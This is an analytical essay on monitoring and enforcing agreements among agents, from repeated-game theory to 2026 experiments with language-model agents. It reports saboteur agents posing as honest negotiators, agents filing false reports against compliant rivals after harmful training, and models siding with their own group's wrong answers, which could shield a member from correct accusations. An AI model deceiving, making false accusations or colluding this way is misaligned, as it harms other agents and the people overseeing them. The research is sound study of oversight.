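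There is some evidence that forgiveness works for people. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had participants play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the move carried out sometimes differed from the one they chose. In the versions where cooperation was an equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning they didn't retaliate after the first defection, and many were also forgiving, meaning they returned to cooperation after a punishment. FORRT's entry of the same title in an atlas of replications records one successful replication.

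Leniency reduces false alarms, but a counterpart that understands the rule can exploit it. If the agents punish only after two heavy queries in a row, the chance that a compliant counterpart triggers punishment within 20 rounds falls from 64% to 4.5%. But a counterpart that runs a heavy query every other round is never punished, although it runs ten times as many heavy queries as the agreement allows. A test of its whole record would detect the excess.

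### When observers see different things

Test-then-punish relies on all the players seeing the same actions. If a third agent starts using the database, the other two may see different parts of what it does. Suppose each of them independently has a 70% chance of noticing any given heavy query by the newcomer, and starts punishing after noticing three. Once the newcomer has run four, each observer has a 65% chance of having noticed at least three, and there is a 45% chance that exactly one of them is ready to punish.

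If only one observer starts punishing, the other sees a partner running heavy queries for no apparent reason, so its test begins to count against the observer that is enforcing the agreement. An observer that foresees this may hesitate to punish even when its own evidence is strong, because it doesn't know what the other has seen. A public signal has the advantage that everyone can use it to decide when to start punishing and when to resume cooperation, according to *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016), which applies repeated games to organisations that share information about cyberattacks.

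Game theorists have found ways to sustain cooperation under private monitoring. In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy would remain optimal even if the player knew exactly what the other had seen, so players don't need to guess one another's evidence. *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016) uses this kind of equilibrium for players in several Prisoner's Dilemmas at once. But such results usually depend on players being indifferent between following the strategy and doing something else, as *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2023) points out. An agent with any small additional reason to deviate would therefore do so.

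Another approach is to let the players communicate. In that 2023 paper's model, each player sends a public message after seeing its private signal. In the database example, the two observers could report the heavy queries they noticed and apply one test to the combined list. They would then agree on when to punish, but an observer could lie, for example to have a rival excluded.

If two observers' signals usually match when everyone cooperates and often differ after a violation, a mismatch is evidence of a violation even when neither signal is informative alone. *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment based on the theoretical finding that players can maintain cooperation if their signals are correlated and the strength of the correlation depends on their actions.

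Reports also take time to arrive. *On the Effectiveness of Punishments in a Repeated Epidemic Dissemination Game* (2013) studies computers that are supposed to pass messages to their neighbours and that accuse those that don't. The shape of the network determines how late an accusation arrives and whether some computers ever receive it. A computer that hasn't received it can't join the punishment. In the database example, three extra rounds of delay on top of 12 would raise the required discount factor from 0.95 to 0.96. The paper assumes that computers pass accusations on faithfully, but an accused computer has reason not to.

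A central monitor avoids most of these problems. Le Treust and Lasaulce (2012), in *Transforming Monitoring Structures with Resilient Encoders. Application to Repeated Games*, add an outside monitor that sees every action. In a wireless network, a base station could do this for the phones connected to it. The monitor compresses each block of past actions into a short message and broadcasts it to all the players, who combine it with what they saw themselves to reconstruct what everyone did. This works even if one player varies its actions to disrupt the code, as long as the channel can carry the information the players lack. The players learn about each block only after it ends, but then they all have the same record and can use strategies like grim trigger.

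In the database, the server could publish a log of who ran which queries, and all three agents could apply the same test to it. But if the server attributed one agent's queries to another, everyone would punish the wrong agent, and no one would have separate evidence to correct the mistake.

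## How well do language-model agents judge one another's compliance?

The tests described so far rely on calculation. A language-model agent can also judge compliance by reading the record, as a person would. This lets it consider excuses and broken promises that are hard to put into a formula, but nothing ensures that it weighs each piece of evidence correctly. Experiments from 2026 show when its judgement is reliable.

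### Finding a saboteur

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, five language-model agents negotiate over projects such as a permit for city freight depots. A deal settles five issues, with four options for each, and needs four of the five votes. Four parties want a deal but have different priorities. The fifth poses as an ordinary party but does best if the talks fail. The norm is to bargain in good faith. Rejecting an offer doesn't necessarily break this norm, because an honest party may be holding out for a better deal.

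The same parties play 20 games together, and the researchers ran ten such series in each condition. Between games, agents keep only a trust score from 0 to 1 for each counterpart. The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning on. The other models either reached a deal nearly every time or often accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal.

The researchers compared three ways of updating trust. The model could use its own criteria, or it could fill in a rubric of five measures, such as how often a party's vote was decisive in blocking a deal. The third way adapts Jøsang and Ismail's beta reputation system. The model only counts good and bad events in the transcript, and a program does the rest. A party earns a good mark by accepting an offer that meets its own stated conditions, for example, and a bad one by breaking a commitment. Turning down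 offers counts as neither. For P good events and N bad ones in a game, the program updates two running totals, r and s, which start at zero, and takes the usual Beta mean with a uniform prior:

r = 0.9 × (old r) + P / (P + N)

s = 0.9 × (old s) + N / (P + N)

trust = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Three good events and one bad one in the first game give a trust score of 0.58. Each game with any events adds one unit of evidence in total, so ten broken promises in a game without good events count the same as one. Because old evidence fades, the trust score always stays between 0.08 and 0.92.

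An agent detected the saboteur if it trusted the saboteur less than every honest party. Random scores would do this a quarter of the time. When two of the honest parties were hard bargainers, detection rates had reached 82.5% to 100% by the fifth game. Averaged over all 20 games, Gemini did better with its own criteria (98%) than with the rubric (74% to 77%). Grok did better with the rubric (96% to 97%) than with its own criteria (75% to 89%). The beta system stayed between 89% and 96% with both.

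Detecting saboteurs from votes alone would have taken longer. Without trust scores, hard bargainers using Gemini rejected 72% of the offers that were good enough for them. A saboteur that rejected every such offer would be only 1.4 times as likely as a hard bargainer to reject each one, so a sequential test would need 15 rejections to reach a threshold of 100. In practice, the other parties can't see which offers are good enough for whom, so each rejection is even weaker evidence. The agents also had the parties' stated reasons, and inconsistencies in those reasons can provide evidence that the votes don't.

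Ranking the saboteur last is easier than giving it a sensible score. Under the beta system, honest parties finished with scores of 0.75 to 0.80, while the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the starting value of 0.5. Grok, using its own criteria and no advice on how to use trust, gave the saboteur 0.62, so an observer that accepted anyone above 0.5 would have accepted it. A trust score of 0.8 also doesn't mean that 80% of such parties are honest, so the detection rates don't show whether the scores are calibrated to how often parties turn out to be honest.

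Some errors came from how the models interpreted trust. When Grok's agents used their own criteria for trust and were given advice on using it, the hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average trust score of 0.56, while the more accommodating agents gave it 0.31. The agents' private reasoning suggests that hard bargainers often took steady rejection as a sign of reliability. Most of this difference disappeared when the agents shared a definition of trust, as they did with the rubric and the beta system.

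The starting score also affected detection more than it should have. When Grok used its own criteria, each new score was 70% of the old score plus 30% of Grok's rating of the latest game, so a starting score shared by everyone can't change how they rank. Yet starting everyone at 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised detection by 14 percentage points. The difference must have come from Grok's ratings, its arithmetic or the course of the games.

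### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

Detecting the saboteur did little by itself to help agents reach a deal. When agents saw their trust scores without advice on how to use them, no method significantly raised the share of games that ended in a deal. With advice, Grok's agreement rate rose from 45.5% to as much as 68.5% in games with one hard bargainer. Gemini's largest gain was 16 percentage points, although its trust scores were sometimes more accurate than Grok's.

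To check whether the advice alone explained the gains, the researchers gave agents the same advice with random scores. These agents did not reach significantly more or fewer deals than agents without scores. In another test, Grok received the scores it had formed when it had no advice, along with advice on using them. Its agreement rate rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points in games with one hard bargainer. In games with two, it rose by 3.5 to 8 points, which could have been due to chance.

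In about 90% of the failed games with two hard bargainers in which Gemini had trust scores, an honest party made an offer that was good enough for every honest party, but one honest party voted against it along with the saboteur. The agent that held out usually knew who the saboteur was. If it expected the saboteur to vote no, it could have worked out that its own vote would decide the outcome, but it noted this in only 0.8% of cases. An estimate of a counterpart's behaviour helps only if the agent uses it to predict the result of each of its own choices.

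Every game had exactly one saboteur, so the experiment doesn't show how agents would judge a group without one. A ranking puts someone last even when everyone is honest, so agents might distrust an honest party. There is some sign of this in Gemini's results with the rubric, where most of its votes on offers from parties it distrusted were on offers from honest hard bargainers.

### Paying to check a teammate

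*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how many coins an agent will pay to avoid relying on a teammate. Four agents must assemble a four-part password, and each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle. In each round, an agent can pass, pay a coin to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, a randomly chosen agent dies. Agents who escape keep what remains of their four coins.

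Three of the agents use the model under test, and a script controls the fourth. Chen compared how often each model paid to check with how often it did so when it had no memory of earlier games. The difference separates trust from a model's general caution. There were ten runs for each pattern of failures, five with a reliable teammate, and at least 50 games without memory. The table gives the average number of checks per game, leaving out games in which the scripted teammate was wrong:

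| Model | No memory | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models learned to check a reliable team much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed how much it checked, and the paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5.4 mini's small drop is significant. Most models checked more if the team failed once early on, but the failure made no difference to Sonnet's total checking.

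Chen found that trust recovered more slowly than it formed and compared this with people, for whom bad impressions outweigh good ones. But an observer that only counts successes and failures would also recover trust slowly. Suppose an agent with four coins is about to volunteer and doubts one answer. Checking leaves it with three coins, so it should check if the chance of an error is above 25%. If it starts from a uniform Beta prior, its estimate of that chance falls to 25% after two correct games. After one failure, it needs five correct games to reach 25%, and after two failures it needs eight.

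The effect of the failures' order is harder to explain by counting. When the teammate failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at that teammate's puzzle. When the failures came in games one and five, the share was 24%. Opus showed a smaller difference, 53% against 37%. These averages partly reflect timing, because in the second pattern some games came after only one failure. But an observer that relied on counting would have estimated the teammate's reliability at nearly the same level in both patterns, averaging 0.58 in the first and 0.61 in the second. By the end of the run, an observer that discounted old evidence would have been slightly more suspicious in the second pattern, because one failure was more recent.

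The models' judgments may still be rational, because two failures in a row are a reason to suspect a lasting fault if faults tend to persist. The agents also had to infer the teammate's errors from conflicting answers or a volunteer's death, so two patterns with the same number of errors may have given them different evidence.

Models also differed in which teammates they checked. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 raised the share of its checks on the teammate that had answered wrongly from 7% to 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its share from 3% to 28%. The two Claude models left theirs at about a quarter, so they kept checking teammates that had made no errors. Computing a posterior for each teammate would have placed most of the suspicion on the one that had answered wrongly.

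Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and did worst. In the games with failures, it volunteered about half as often as GPT-5.1, and 99% of its agents' deaths happened because nobody volunteered. With four agents alive, each has a 25% chance of dying in a round without a volunteer, so an agent that expects nobody else to volunteer does better by volunteering once it is more than 75% sure of the password. GPT-5.1 had the best score in every condition. It lost more of its agents to wrong passwords, but it acted sooner and kept more coins.

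This ranking depends on the game's rules, which penalize delay heavily. If waiting were free and a wrong password killed the whole team, constant checking could be the best policy. Trusting easily also hurt performance in this game. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost level with GPT-5.1 when the teammate was always right, but had the second-lowest score when the teammate failed in the first two games. The scripted teammate was wrong on a fixed schedule, so the experiment tests how well agents judge reliability, not how well they judge deliberate violations.

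### Mistaking habits for norms

An agent also has to know the norm it judges by. *Reading the Room* ran debates that shut out a newcomer unless it followed a hidden rule, and tried 48 rules, such as beginning with an invented word. The newcomer used Gemma 3 4B, and the two other members used GPT-5 nano. The newcomer largely failed to follow the rules when it had only a memory of earlier debates, even when it used a version of Claude Sonnet instead.

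A helper model that edited the newcomer's messages did better, but its success depended heavily on the model and the rule. Helpers using Gemma 4 31B followed the rule in 69% of cases, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 nano. Helpers could include a particular symbol fairly easily, but they used a word an exact number of times in only 17% of cases. Nearly identical rules could give very different results. With one method, Qwen3 8B followed the rule to begin with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but the rule to begin with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

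The helpers tended to copy members' personal habits partly because they mistook those habits for rules. A helper that wrote down the right rule often wrote down several wrong ones too. In one case, the rule required a single symbol, but the helper also listed as required another symbol and two words that members used only out of habit.

The record contained evidence against these extra rules. If only one member has a habit, the group still accepts the other member's messages without it. Suppose compliant members forget a required feature in 5% of messages, and a member without the habit almost never shows it by chance. Each accepted message without the feature then divides the odds that it is required by about 20, and two such messages divide them by about 400. A learner using Bayes' rule would quickly reject the habit as a norm, unless its prior strongly favoured it.

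The experiment tests whether an agent can learn a norm well enough to follow it, and none of the helpers had to judge anyone else. More observations of the same kind might not help a judge that relied on the mistaken description, because the helper already had the evidence and misread it.

### Who is speaking

Agents may also rely on what others say about a suspect. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether language models give the same answer more weight when it comes from their own group. They gave 12 open-weight models questions from nine tasks, along with the answers of seven peers that had all chosen the same wrong option, and measured how often a model switched to that option.

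When the peers had no group label, models adopted the majority's wrong answer 13.3% of the time. Averaged over three kinds of group, the rate was 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. A model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong blue majority 16.4% of the time and a wrong green one 4.2% of the time, so the odds were about 4.5 times higher when the colours matched. The colour carried no information about accuracy, so a Bayesian observer would have ignored it.

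Labels can be informative, but these models didn't use them well. Peers from the same model family may share errors, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between unrelated models. The models instead tended to follow their own family more, though this increase could be due to chance. They were less likely to follow a majority from another family.

Models followed a wrong majority from their own group in 16.7% of their answers. Adding one peer from the other group who gave the correct answer raised that share to 21.4%. In a simple Bayesian model, a correct report can strengthen an observer's belief in a wrong answer only if the observer thinks the source is wrong more often than chance.

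Asking models to reason before answering reduced most of these effects. With unlabelled peers, the rate of following the majority fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and the difference between groups was no longer significant on average. Unverified credentials strongly affected models that answered without reasoning. These models followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time when its members were labelled "safety-aligned" and 6.2% of the time when they were labelled as not safety-aligned.

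Soffer and colleagues tested agreement about facts such as exam answers, so their results don't directly measure judgements of compliance. If the same bias applied to accusations, a group of agents could protect one of its members from an outsider's correct report. Collecting each agent's judgement before it sees the others' would keep them from influencing it.

### Reporting violations

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents act on their judgements by reporting one another for breaking written rules. They simulated marketers competing on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing businesses sharing a lake, with written rules in each setting. Half the agents were compliant. The rest either had prompts that encouraged them to win by any means or had extra training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. The main experiments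 used Qwen3-Next-80B and ran for 15 rounds with eight random seeds.

At first, any report removed its target from the game. Agents with the harmful training broke the rules more often and also filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained them to. Among the marketers and chatbots, reports removed compliant agents almost as fast as they removed violators. In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this is because a competitor that overfishes harms everyone else, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting the real offender.

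The next version had a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, check each report and remove the target only when it found a violation with high confidence. This helped, but a liar could keep filing reports without penalty. Removing every reporter whose report failed the check deterred lies, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake.

Two further versions gave each reporter a reliability score. With v confirmed reports and f rejected ones, the simpler score is

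reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Each report adds the reporter's score to a suspicion total for the target, and the system calls the checker once the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but a known liar's report needs support from other reports. An agent can still keep some influence indefinitely by mixing true reports with false ones. The last version counts each false report more heavily than the one before. If the first counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine, an agent with three confirmed and three rejected reports has a score of 0.21 instead of 0.56. Triggering a check then takes four reports from such agents instead of two.

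Ye and Steinhardt scored each system on how well it removed violators while sparing compliant agents, with 1 meaning no better than random removal. Across 12 combinations of setting and violator, the escalating version scored between 1.8 and 4.5 and came first or second in 11. Removing reporters whose reports failed the check gave scores from 0.7 to 6.8, so it did very well in some cases but worse than random in one. When both removed the same share of violators, the best system removed half the share of compliant agents that the original system did.

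The simpler reliability score is a correct Bayesian estimate if each reporter's accuracy is constant and the checker makes no errors. The escalating score is a penalty and doesn't estimate accuracy. An honest reporter that is right in 90 of 100 reports scores 0.89 on the simpler formula but 0.36 on the escalating one, and its escalating score keeps falling as it makes more reports with the same accuracy. That matters little in 15 rounds, but in a permanent system it would gradually silence the most active honest reporters.

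Neither version limits the chance that a compliant agent is ever removed, whereas a sequential test would. If the checker wrongly confirmed 2% of reports and rivals triggered a check on a compliant agent in each of 15 rounds, that agent would have a 26% chance of removal. Using reliability scores to ignore repeat liars lowers this risk but doesn't set an upper limit on it.

The error rates also depend on a strict definition of a violator. Ye and Steinhardt counted an agent as a violator if it broke a rule at least once in 15 rounds. An agent with a 5% chance of slipping each round would meet that definition 54% of the time, even though an observer of the job queue would call it compliant. They used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to label violations. Its labels matched those of a more expensive judge for 81% to 89% of agents and tended to miss violations, so some reports that counted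 as false may have been accurate.

The results measure which agents each system removed. They don't show whether the threat of removal made the remaining agents follow the rules more often.
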